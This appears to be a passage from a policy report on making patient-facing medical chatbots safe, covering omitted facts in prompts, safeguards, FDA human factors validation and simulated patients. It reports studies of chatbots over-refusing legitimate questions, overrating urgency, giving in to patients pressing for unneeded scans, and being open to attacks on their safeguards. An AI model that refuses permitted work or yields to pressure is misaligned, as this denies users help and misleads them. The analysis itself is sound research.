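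More of the replies, 60%, gave conditional advice, such as to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading is above a certain level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues defend this as the sensible first turn of a conversation, and the clinician who checked a sample of the replies rated 20 of 23 as safe. Conditional advice is less reassuring for the man with the sore knee, because "Take ibuprofen unless you are on a blood thinner" leaves him to work out that his heart pills are a blood thinner.

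#### What MAI-DxO does and does not test

The most impressive evidence that software can choose good questions comes from a Microsoft study that Science published on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

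This answers one common objection to asking first, that a machine cannot tell which facts it lacks. But unlike a simulated case, a person may forget a drug, not realize that one they take is an anticoagulant, insist that the pain is heartburn, or close the window halfway through. MAI-DxO could also expose some false beliefs by ordering tests, which a chatbot on a phone normally cannot do. In the Oxford trial, much of the loss occurred between the person and the chatbot, and MAI-DxO has not yet been tested on that exchange.

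Researchers can make simulated patients less cooperative. In *MEDPI* (2026), Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues had nine models interview 366 simulated patients, who had memories and moods and decided at each turn what to say and withhold. All nine models scored poorly on listing the possible diagnoses, and GPT-5, among the strongest, got between 60% and 70% of the marks for core medical competence. These results can't be fairly compared with Microsoft's, because the models were older, had only a plain instruction to act as a doctor, and were marked by other models. We would learn more about prompts from a trial of MAI-DxO with patients like these than from either existing study.

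### Protective measures

Protective measures do not stop the user from writing a bad prompt, but they can catch it before the advice does harm.

The most dependable safeguard is a fixed rule. The manufacturer lists the facts that make each kind of advice dangerous, and ordinary software checks whether the conversation covers them. If the tool is about to suggest ibuprofen and the conversation doesn't show whether the user takes a blood thinner, the software holds the answer back. Rules can also catch contradictions and implausible values. A mother who types "36" for her four-year-old's weight almost certainly means pounds, since 36 kg is a normal weight for a child of about eleven.

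A second language model could look for gaps without a list, but one study suggests it would do so poorly. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether models could spot medical answers that left out something important for the patient's safety. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. The study tested incomplete answers rather than incomplete prompts, but spotting what is missing is much the same skill in both cases.

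Asking the model how sure it is does not work well either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), the chatbots reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 emergencies they underrated. Having several models confer has also worked poorly. *Cancer-Myth* reports that a group of AI agents playing different medical roles still went along with the false beliefs in patients' questions. A second model may be a useful extra check, but on this evidence a manufacturer should not rely on it as the main safeguard.

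A tool can refuse to answer when it lacks a fact it needs. Chen and colleagues trained two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests. GPT-4o mini then rejected all 100 misleading requests about cancer drugs that it had not seen in training, up from 12 before the training. However, of 20 reasonable requests, the retrained GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 and Llama 3 with 12. The sample is small, but a product that refused 25 to 40 percent of legitimate questions would be irritating to use. It is usually better to withhold only the dangerous part. The tool can tell the man how to rest his knee and when to see a doctor, and hold back the name of a drug until he has answered one question. Deliberate attempts to defeat such safeguards are a separate problem, and *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports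 that all the models it covers are substantially vulnerable to them.

**Escalation.** Some prompts call for a human or an emergency number. UpDoc's lock is one trigger for this kind of escalation. Triggers have to be predictable, and the one in ChatGPT Health, which shows a banner with a suicide crisis line number, was not. One test patient, aged 27, wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared for all 16 versions of his message without test results, but for none of the 16 that also included normal laboratory results. It appeared for only four of 14 versions of several such cases, and more reliably for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

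Normal blood results have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. This patient lost the crisis-line banner by adding true, harmless information, whereas the man with the sore knee supplied too little. A manufacturer that tests its triggers only on short, incomplete prompts would miss this kind of failure.

### Warnings and prompting tips

The third and weakest kind of control is information for the user, such as a notice that the tool makes mistakes or a tip to list all medicines. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* notes that patients often use these models with no formal training or deep understanding of their limits, which is a reason to doubt that they will follow written advice about prompting. Following a tip requires the user to judge what is relevant, and the man on warfarin lacks that judgement.

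Clinicians may benefit more, since a single line advising them to paste in the whole case could help them avoid the less detailed answers that summaries get.

A general disclaimer on the first screen is easy to skip, but a warning beside the recommendation ("Do not take ibuprofen if you take warfarin, also sold as Coumadin") reaches the user when he is about to act, in words he can compare with the label on his bottle. It would be a reasonable final safeguard if earlier controls failed.

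### The controls applied to the man on warfarin

His message is short, true and calm. That defeats several controls that work well on other prompts.

| Control | Would it have caught the omission? | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting only options that are safe with warfarin | It makes the omission harmless | He may need, or already have, a stronger drug |
| Required field for blood thinners | Yes | He does not recognise his tablets in the wording, or picks "no" to get past the form |
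| Medication list from his record | Yes | The tool has no access, or the list is out of date |
| Question before naming a drug | Yes | He misunderstands it, or leaves |
| Rule that blocks ibuprofen until the fact is known | Yes | The manufacturer forgot to list the drug or the interaction |
| Check for contradictions | No, as his message has none | |
| Escalation to emergency care | No, as a sore knee is not alarming | |
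| General tip to list all medicines | Probably not | He never reads it, or thinks his tablets are irrelevant |
| Warning beside the recommendation | Perhaps | He skims the answer |

The best combination is the rule, the question and the record. The rule makes the tool ask, and the record covers the case where the user answers wrongly. If the user types "no" and their record lists warfarin, the check for contradictions can also work, because the software has two statements to compare. If the tool has no access to records, a question that names the common drugs is the strongest control left. It costs very little to build, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that it was beyond reasonable means.

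### The costs of caution

Every question takes time, and some people will give up. The experiments described above can't show how many, because they used simulated patients, which don't lose interest and leave. Most of the conversations in *Directional AI Advice* ended after a single reply. Some of those patients had what they needed, but others might not have stayed to answer a question.

Rough arithmetic helps here, using the invented figures from the risk table: a million painkiller questions a year, 5,000 of them from people on warfarin who leave it out, and 2,000 dangerous answers. Suppose the tool asks everyone about blood thinners, and nine in ten of the 5,000 answer correctly. The number of dangerous answers falls to

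5,000 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 200

Now suppose that 3% of users leave when they see the question and ask another chatbot that behaves as the first one used to. Of the 5,000, that is 150 people:

(4,850 × 0.1 × 0.4) + (150 × 0.4) = 194 + 60 = 254

The question is still well worth asking, although it makes no difference to 199 of every 200 users. Each further question is less worthwhile, because it drives a few more people away and is less likely to matter. A tool that went through a full medical questionnaire before discussing a sore knee would probably lose many of its users to one that asked nothing. The sensible limit is to ask only for facts that could change the answer.

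The other drawback is sending too many people for care. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots underrated only 5.5% of the emergencies, but 763 of their 786 errors overstated the urgency. For cases that needed an appointment within a week, they chose the right level less than a fifth of the time. ChatGPT Health likewise overrated 83 of 128 minor complaints, mostly by recommending a routine appointment, and sent none to an emergency department.

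Models can also give in when a patient presses for care. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients asked for treatment or scans they did not need. GPT-5 never agreed to opioids for back pain or antibiotics for a sinus infection, but it agreed to a CT scan for a headache 52% of the time.

Underrating an emergency can kill someone, while an unnecessary appointment mostly wastes time and money, so a manufacturer is right to accept more unnecessary appointments than underrated emergencies. But there is a limit, because clinics fill up, and people who have twice gone to hospital for nothing may ignore the third warning, much as staff switch off a ventilator alarm that sounds all day.

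A manufacturer does not always have to choose between the two errors, though it may say that it did. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three recent models on questions about breathing problems.

| Model | Rated too low | Rated too high | High-risk cases rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 8% |
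| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% | 22% |

Of the three models, the one that missed the fewest urgent cases also raised the fewest false alarms, though the differences in false alarms were small enough to be due to chance. Given these results, a company that built its symptom checker on the weakest model could not easily claim that it had to miss those emergencies to avoid needless hospital visits.

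## Human factors validation applied to a language model tool

A manufacturer that has designed its chatbot to ask about blood thinners still has to show that people who take them answer correctly. Makers of other devices do this with a human factors validation test, in which people like the future users try the finished product at the end of development. The FDA's 2016 human factors guidance still describes the test well, because the August 2026 revision mostly changed definitions.

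### The test, step by step

Suppose a company is about to sell a chatbot that advises the public on everyday aches and pains. Under the FDA's guidance, its test would go roughly like this:

1. The company recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they would do different tasks or would probably handle the device differently, so patients and doctors count separately, as do teenagers and adults. The company's own employees normally can't take part. Participants should live in the United States, partly because units of measure differ between countries.
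2. It writes scenarios that cover every critical task and defines success for each one in advance. For the sore knee, success means that the user ends up with a painkiller he can safely take with warfarin. Rare tasks belong in the test if an error could cause serious harm.
3. It sets up the final version of the product in realistic conditions, including poor light, noise or distractions if these would affect real users.
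4. It trains participants only as real customers would be trained, and then leaves a gap of an hour to a day or more, because people forget. Nobody trains the buyers of a pain chatbot, so these participants get no training.
5. Participants use the product alone. The moderator does not help them or ask them to think aloud, since people do not normally narrate what they are doing. Instructions are available if real users would have them, but nobody tells participants to read them.
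6. Observers record errors, near misses and signs of confusion. Afterwards, an interviewer asks neutral questions, such as "Was anything confusing?", and goes through each error with the participant.
7. The company looks for the cause of each error, especially in the design of the interface.

The FDA wants the test to catch errors that users do not notice, which matters a great deal for a chatbot. A man asking about a sore knee could leave out a fact that the chatbot needs to answer safely, then tell the interviewer that everything had gone well. The observers therefore need a list of such facts to check against the transcript.

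For the last step, root-cause analysis, the FDA's guidance offers a close precedent for incomplete prompts in a table of invented test results. In one, a user who is interrupted while entering a patient's data leaves some fields blank without realising it. In another, American users enter a patient's weight in pounds when the device accepts only kilograms. The table lists the potential harm in both cases as serious injury or death. It attributes the errors to information the device did not give the user, and proposes an alert for empty fields and a more noticeable unit. The same reasoning would identify the cause in the sore knee case as "user did not know that the tool needed his list of medicines" and the fix as a question from the tool.

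It is harder to reproduce a patient's ignorance of which details matter. The company has to tell a participant playing a man on warfarin that he takes the drug, and a card that reads "You take warfarin" will probably prompt him to mention it. A better test would recruit 15 people who actually take a blood thinner and ask them to get advice about a sore knee, which they would not have to follow.

This would also remove an excuse for omitted medicines. The FDA lets a company set aside errors caused by the test itself, which it calls test artifacts. In its example, a participant does not check an expiry date because she never imagined a test would use expired parts. A company could similarly dismiss every omitted medicine by arguing that the participant wasn't really taking it. The FDA warns that many such explanations may mean the test was unrealistic and needs repeating.

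### Passing and failing

To pass, a tool should go through testing without any use errors or problems that could cause serious harm and that a change to the interface could eliminate or reduce. The FDA sets no permitted failure rate. If one participant in 15 doesn't mention that he takes warfarin and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, the company has a problem to fix, because the chatbot could have asked what other medicines he takes.

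A product can still pass after a serious error if the company shows that reducing the risk further is not possible or practical and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The FDA gives the example of people testing a blood glucose meter who skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know about infection, but "that's just not how I do it." The agency would accept this risk, since redesigning the interface probably wouldn't change their behaviour. A chatbot company could make a similar argument about a participant who understands a plain question about blood thinners but answers "no" because he thinks it is none of the chatbot's business. The argument would not apply if he answered "no" because he didn't know that his heart pills are a blood thinner, since the question could have named the brands.

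If a tool fails human factors validation, the FDA does not accept a promise of clearer instructions or more training without new test data showing that the change reduces the risk to an acceptable level. It also does not accept a promise to fix a known flaw in a later version. An untested remedy may have no effect, like the extra label that nurses in Alberta did not appear to read.

A chatbot's developer might be tempted to promise an extra line in the model's hidden instructions. This is a design change, so it ranks above a warning to the user, but it also needs a retest because the instruction Omar and colleagues tried only partly worked. The retest can be limited to the tasks the change affects.

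### What 15 people can show

The FDA bases its practical minimum of 15 participants on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Faulkner drew smaller samples from the 60 to see what share of the known problems each would have found. Samples of five found 86% on average but sometimes only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%, and doubling the sample size to 30 raised the average by only about two points. The FDA notes that some devices need more than 15 participants.

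Faulkner's "known" problems were those that turned up among the 60 participants. An error that one user in 100 makes has only a 45% chance of appearing in a group that size, so the study could easily have missed rare errors.

If a proportion p of users make an error, the chance of seeing it at least once among n users is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of users who make the error | Chance of seeing it among 15 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
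|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 3% | 1,497 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the true error rate when no participant makes the error. With 15 participants, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that none of them would make the error (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

In the invented warfarin example, half of the people on warfarin don't mention it to the chatbot, which then suggests ibuprofen or a similar drug 40% of the time, so one in five people on warfarin gets dangerous advice. A test with 15 people on warfarin would have a 96% chance of showing the dangerous advice at least once, and would almost certainly show that people omit the drug.

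Once the chatbot asks about blood thinners, 5% of people on warfarin still answer wrongly under the same figures, and a new test with 15 participants has a 54% chance of catching at least one wrong answer. Dangerous advice now reaches 2% of people on warfarin, and the test has a 26% chance of catching a case. The company would probably observe no dangerous advice, although the chatbot would still give it to 200 people a year.

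The FDA describes validation as "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise", meant to find the part of the interface that causes an error and improve it. This works well for a pump, which shows every nurse the same menu. If one nurse in 15 misreads the menu, the company can find out what misled her and rewrite the menu without knowing whether 3% or 20% of nurses would make the mistake. ISMP Canada learned a lot about the Alberta pump from five runs. The FDA also doubts that anyone could calculate a statistically "correct" sample size, because the chance of running into a problem varies from person to person and is unknown before the test.

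### Where a chatbot strains the method

A pump has a limited number of screens, so a company can test a participant on every critical task. If 15 participants each do ten tasks with a chatbot, they produce 150 conversations, but customers may phrase the same ten requests in millions of ways. Listing the facts that make each kind of advice dangerous keeps the number of scenarios manageable, but the models Gourabathina and colleagues tested also changed their advice when only the tone or spelling changed.

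Validation testing works best when a device responds the same way to the same user action, but a chatbot's answers can vary. In the Oxford trial, two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words and got opposite advice. A participant who doesn't mention his warfarin and gets safe advice may therefore have been lucky. At the invented 40% rate, if three participants leave it out, there is a 22% chance (0.6³) that none of them sees a dangerous answer. Observers should count the omission as an error whatever the chatbot replies. The company can also save each participant's opening message and run it through the chatbot several hundred times, which costs very little. This works only for the opening message, because later messages depend on the chatbot's replies.

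A test session usually lasts an hour or two, so it can miss problems that arise over months of use, such as when a man mentions his warfarin in March and asks about his knee in June without mentioning the drug again. The FDA tells companies to include repeated use in the test where it is typical, and to test under actual conditions when simulation is inadequate. Its example is a home dialysis machine, since results from a conference room may not apply in a home. It also warns against relying only on home users' self-reports. A chatbot is easier to monitor than a dialysis machine because it can log everything participants type over several weeks, with their consent. But the FDA may require an investigational device exemption before such a trial can begin, and participants who know that researchers will read their messages may hold things back.

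**Emergencies.** Real emergencies are rare, but a scenario can put a participant straight into one. The participant won't be in pain or afraid, though, and nobody can recruit people who are having a stroke. Companies could base their scenarios on recordings of emergency calls, which at least preserve how frightened people describe their symptoms.

A chatbot for the general public has more distinct user groups than most devices. The FDA suggests dividing users by characteristics that affect how they use the interface, such as age and literacy. Four groups (adults, teenagers, parents asking about a child, and people with limited health literacy) would bring the minimum to 60 participants.

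### Simulated patients

A company needs about 1,500 conversations for each task to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in every 500. Few companies would pay for that many human participants, but a language model can simulate the patient in all of them overnight.

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a tool that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. Each simulated patient had a medical profile built from real American health records, a level of health literacy, and a cooperative, distracted or adversarial manner. The tool had to match what patients described to medical concepts, and patients may refer to the same drug as "my morning pill for my nerves" or by its name and dose. Across 500 conversations, the tool's first match was correct 81.9%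 of the time for patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% for those with limited literacy. Its recommendations also became less accurate as literacy fell.

A gap of this size is a good reason to recruit 15 real people with limited health literacy, and choosing whom to test may be the best use of simulation. The gap is weaker evidence of how often the tool fails in practice. Shawon and colleagues checked whether the simulated patients followed their profiles and found that 96.6% of the 8,210 medical concepts they expressed were accurate. This shows that the simulator followed its instructions, but people with limited health literacy may not write the way those instructions describe.

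Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared language models with people, as this question requires, although their tasks came from airline and shop customer service. They took a standard test in which a language model plays the customer and had 451 people play the part instead, with the same 165 tasks and software agent. They then compared 31 models with these people on an index from 0 to 100. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

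The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start, and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they adapted instead of objecting as a person would. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. This is a serious bias for a test of incomplete prompts, because the test studies how people fail to volunteer information. Stronger models were not reliably better at simulating people, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than the more capable GPT-5.1.

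When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent's success rate was fairly close to its rate with people. The two differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points across levels of difficulty, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for how closely its style resembled people's, while people scored 87.4. A simulator can therefore get the overall success rate about right while writing quite unlike a person, which is a problem if the company wants to know which patients the tool fails.

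There is less research on simulated patients, and it mostly concerns training for clinicians. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (January 2026) found that models playing patients were reasonably accurate about medicine, but that their replies differed considerably from those of real patients, which were more fragmented and colloquial. *PSI-Bench* (2026) also reports differences between simulated and real patients with depression. Because privacy rules make real consultations difficult to access, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares virtual patients with human actors instead.

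*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in judging AI assistants over several turns. But *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) still lists excessive helpfulness and premature disclosure among simulators' known failures.

More conversations do not correct this kind of bias. Suppose that half of real patients omit their warfarin but only 5% of simulated patients do, and that the chatbot suggests ibuprofen in 40% of the incomplete conversations:

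- Real patients: 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% get dangerous advice
- Simulated patients: 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% get dangerous advice

A million simulated conversations would give a very precise estimate of 2%, which is ten times too low.

It would be safer to measure what patients leave out separately from how the chatbot handles the gaps, using human participants for the first and repeated runs for the second. About 100 participants would be enough to estimate an omission rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, whereas 15 would leave a margin of about 25 points. The company could replay the participants' opening messages thousands of times and use simulated patients only for later turns, with instructions to withhold facts as often as the participants did. It should then compare the simulated conversations with the human ones on each critical task, and trust the simulation only where the two agree.

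Turning failures into a probability of injury takes further assumptions. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework* describes an attempt to do this for chatbots that might talk with a suicidal user, based on how 14 models performed on conversations that another model wrote and psychiatrists checked. The estimated probability that a hazard would lead to a hazardous situation ranged from 2 in 100 million to 26 in 100,000. Such estimates may help a company compare models, but they are a poor reason to call a life-threatening error acceptable.

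### What the company sends to the FDA

Companies do not always have to submit their validation results. The FDA's guidance on what to include in an application, which took effect on 1 August 2026, sorts applications into three categories through four questions. Fiala and Maiorana explained them at an FDA event in July:

- **Decision point A:** Does the application concern a change to a device that the FDA has already authorised? Companies can also answer yes for a new device if they are relying on human factors evidence from one of their own products with a similar interface. If not, they go straight to point C.
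- **Decision point B:** Does the change affect the user interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling? If not, the application is in category 1.
- **Decision point C:** Does a new device have any critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? If not, the application is in category 2.
- **Decision point D:** Given the interface's history and complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls, should the company submit validation data? The answer is category 3 for yes and category 2 for no.

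| Category | What the company submits |
|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | The same, plus descriptions of the users and interface, known use problems, and the reasons for not submitting validation data |
| 3 | A full report, including the use-related risk analysis and the validation test |

The answer at A is no for the new pain chatbot because the company has no earlier product, so the chatbot skips B. The answer at C is yes because advice on painkillers for people who take warfarin is a critical task.

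At decision point D, a company could try to avoid submitting its test by arguing that a chat window is about as simple as an interface can be and that almost everyone has used one. The FDA's examples offer some support. A new single-use lancet falls into category 2 despite having critical tasks, because its parts are simple and similar to those of lancets that have been on sale for years. The guidance also describes complex interfaces in terms of programming, monitoring and systems with many steps (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*), and a chat window has no obvious steps.

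The argument is weak, however, because people's familiarity with chat windows does not give this product a record of safe medical use. According to *Decision Point D and Other Changes*, the guidance counts novel technology and known use errors with a type of device as reasons to submit validation data, and research has documented many errors with health chatbots. At the July event, Maiorana declined to define a complex interface and said that features such as artificial intelligence keep changing what "complex" means. A patient-facing language model tool that gives advice on medicines is therefore likely to be in category 3.

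Even a successful argument would save the company little. Fiala confirmed that the category determines what a company submits, not how it should test the device. Lenz expects FDA reviewers to ask for the results anyway, and thinks inspectors may look more closely at human factors records that companies keep in their files.

### When the model changes

The FDA's example of a category 1 application is software that marks suspicious spots during an examination of the gut. The company improves the detection algorithm but leaves the screen, users, instructions and training unchanged. The sample text that Fiala and Maiorana presented for this case is two paragraphs long and concludes that no new human factors data is necessary. That is sensible for this device because the doctor still looks at the same display and responds to the markers in the same way.

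A chatbot company could reuse those paragraphs almost word for word when it replaces its language model, since the text box and labelling would stay the same. But the FDA's definition of a user interface includes the device's "logic of operation", and Research Collective notes that the revised definition still mentions device logic. In a chatbot, much of that logic is the model, which determines whether the man with the sore knee sees a question about his medicines or the word "ibuprofen".

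In its 2022 draft of the submission guidance, the FDA advised companies to consider whether an interface change influences the user's "cognitive and/or visual perception", and added that increasing or reducing the number of steps in a critical task may count as affecting that task. If an update makes the chatbot stop asking about blood thinners, the user loses a step that served as a safety control. On this reading, the answers at points B and C are both yes, and the company has to justify itself at point D.

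Such changes are likely in practice. The triage retest showed that models differ widely in how often they ask questions, so a company that swapped one model for another could change how its product interviews patients without changing its interface.

Requiring a new human factors test for every update would be excessive, because companies revise models often and some would delay safety improvements to avoid the cost. Decision point D allows a compromise, in which a company can submit a justification instead of new validation data. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, considers this option especially valuable for changes to existing devices.

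Stored conversations could supply much of the evidence. The company would replay the messages from its original human test through the old and new models and compare, for each critical task, how often each model asks the necessary question and how often it gives dangerous advice. With 1,000 replays of each version, a drop from 95% to 90% in how often the model asks the question would be clearly distinguishable from chance. If the differences stay within limits the company set beforehand, a written justification in category 2 seems reasonable. If they don't, the company should run a new test with people on the affected tasks.

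Replays can't show how users would respond to a new model, because the people who wrote the stored messages were talking to the old one. A new model may ask the same question at the end of a much longer reply, where fewer people will read it, or sound so confident that users stop volunteering details. The company should therefore repeat the human test from time to time, even when the replays show no difference. It also needs to know when the model has changed. If it rents the model from another developer, it should insist on a fixed version and on notice before the developer retires it. Otherwise, its validation results could stop applying without warning.

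## What current AI guidance asks about user input

The FDA developed human factors validation for devices such as pumps and glucose meters. Regulators have since written separate documents on AI, most of which begin with the model's accuracy. The documents vary in how much they cover the person who supplies the model's input.

### The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell an AI device of any kind. The FDA issued it as a draft marked "Not for Implementation", and the final wording may differ. The agency's plan for the year to 30 September 2026, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, put the final version on its lower-priority B-list. The guidance on human factors submissions was on the same list, and the FDA finalised that guidance in May 2026.

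The draft includes user error in the risk assessment. It repeats the FDA's 1996 statement that manufacturers should identify hazards in normal and fault conditions and calculate the risks, "including those resulting from user error". It also refers manufacturers to ISO 14971 and to AAMI CR34971, a companion document on applying that standard to machine learning. The assessment should consider everyone who uses the device, including people who only interpret its results.

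After that, the FDA concentrates on information that goes from the device to the user. It warns that people may misunderstand an AI device's output or lack the information they need to judge it. The man with the sore knee has the opposite problem, because he knows something the device needs. A manufacturer can still connect the draft to his omission by reasoning that he lacked information about how to use the tool, since he did not know it needed his list of medicines. But the draft doesn't state that connection.

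#### Input as a measurement

The FDA's draft guidance asks manufacturers to describe in the labelling what the model takes in, any steps the user must take to prepare the data, and the skills those steps require. If losing an input could stop the device from producing a result, the labelling should explain the effect. The draft's examples of input are mostly signals, images and samples.

In the FDA's worked example, software looks for an invented "Disease X" in a ten-second heart trace from one of four compatible machines. If the trace fails a quality check, the software shows an error message instead of a result. This works because a heart trace has a specification to check against. A chatbot has no such specification for a question about a sore knee, and it can write a fluent answer even when the list of medicines is missing.

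Another example is closer to a prompt fault. A hospital and a manufacturer may both hold data labelled "sex", when one means sex at birth and the other means the sex that patients report. Nobody has entered anything wrong, but the device will misread the data. A sentence can cause the same problem, as when the woman says she "doubled up" on her tablets.

The FDA states in an appendix on transparency that telling users about a significant clinical risk "alone may not be an adequate risk control". A chatbot company that wrote "list all your medicines" in its instructions would therefore follow the labelling advice literally, but that may not be enough. The EU's order of priorities also puts warnings last.

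#### Testing the model and the person

The FDA's draft guidance recommends that companies validating a model assess how well it performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as far as the risk justifies it. Much of the draft's discussion of changing inputs concerns new patient populations, altered equipment and corrupted data. But the phrase is broad enough to include a patient who writes in capitals or calls a drug "my heart pill", and a chatbot manufacturer would struggle to argue that such changes are unforeseeable.

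The FDA also distinguishes between testing a model alone and testing "the Human-AI team". For software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, companies typically run a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without the software. Testing the team matters more when the device leaves more to a person. For a chatbot, the choice of test can matter a great deal, as the gap between the models and their users in the Oxford trial showed. Under the draft, a company could give more weight to either result, depending on the intended use. For a product that advises patients directly, the relevant result is the one for patients using it.

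An FDA appendix on statistics uses skin photographs to illustrate a warning that also applies well to chatbots. If two devices use the same diagnostic model but device A rejects more images as low quality than device B does, device A will appear more accurate because some of the images it rejects were good pictures of difficult cases. The FDA recommends that companies report how many cases their device rejects, and recalculate accuracy as if the model had got them all wrong.

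A chatbot that declines to answer vague questions does the same thing. Of 1,000 invented questions, 800 are complete and 200 are vague. Two tools use the same model, which answers about 95% of the complete questions and half of the vague ones correctly.

| | Tool A refuses vague questions | Tool B answers everything |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 760 | 860 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 140 |
| No answer | 200 | 0 |
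| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 95% | 86% |
| Accuracy if every refusal counts as wrong | 76% | 86% |

Tool A is not necessarily the worse design, since it gives 100 fewer wrong answers. But its 95% figure does not show that 200 people got no help, and people with limited health literacy would probably be overrepresented among them. A tool that asked those 200 people for the missing detail could do better than either tool, but the company would learn this only if it counted them.

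#### Usability below the threshold of serious harm

Appendix D of the draft is about usability. If a device has a critical task, the FDA refers the manufacturer to its human factors guidance and expects a validation test. The rest of the appendix applies when the manufacturer doesn't need to submit a test but the device relies on the user's understanding to control a risk. The manufacturer should then show that users can find and apply the relevant information. For a complicated device, this could mean a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next.

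The human factors guidance focuses on serious harm, but in the appendix the FDA goes further and says companies may need to address "any potential risk associated with misuse, including misinterpretation". It says AI devices are prone to such errors because users often cannot check a recommendation, especially if they have little training or must act quickly. Both conditions apply to a patient at home with chest pain. The FDA is mostly concerned with misuse of the output, which is reasonable because many people in the Oxford trial overlooked a relevant condition that was already on the screen. But a test designed only around the output would not catch a patient leaving out the warfarin.

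The draft also covers monitoring after sale. A monitoring plan might look for missing values, duplicate records, shifts in input data and changes in users' behaviour. Software can easily count empty fields in a database, but it can count facts missing from a chat only if the manufacturer has first listed the facts each kind of advice requires.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The discussion paper on generative AI comes much closer to the problem of bad prompts, but it is not policy. The FDA says it did not consider in the paper whether it already has the legal powers to do what the paper describes. The FDA asks 26 questions in the paper, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments.

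The FDA could take a long time to issue binding or even advisory text. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, draws a comparison with the agency's earlier work on AI, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and led to an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy one clearance at a time.

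#### Two axes of risk

The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how strongly the software directs or takes action, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics describes four steps on the activity axis:

1. The software gives information without recommending anything, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
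2. It gives information that points towards an action, such as urging someone to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts alone.

Advice to use hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust insulin ranks high, even though the software only supplies words. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

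The consequences axis covers wrong outputs whatever their cause. If a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to a man on warfarin, the output is wrong for him, and the company cannot excuse it by pointing out that he didn't mention the warfarin. This supports treating prompt faults as the manufacturer's concern.

The grid becomes difficult to use when the severity depends on the missing fact. Advice about a sore knee looks much like advice about poison ivy, and for most users a poor answer means a few more days of pain, but for someone on warfarin it could be fatal. In one of the FDA's own examples, software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep throat rates lower than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. But the usual antibiotics for strep are penicillins, and a patient may forget to mention an allergy. A company that rates its tool for the typical user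 will rate it too low. It would be safer to rate each function as if the user had left out the most dangerous fact that people predictably leave out. The FDA's human factors guidance already treats severity this way.

Covington points out that the paper does not settle which functions count as devices, what evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. A chatbot company therefore can't yet use the paper to work out what it would have to submit.

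#### Patients and long conversations

The FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency raises the same question about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field. The argument applies equally to input, because a patient who can't tell that an answer is wrong usually can't tell which fact would have made it right.

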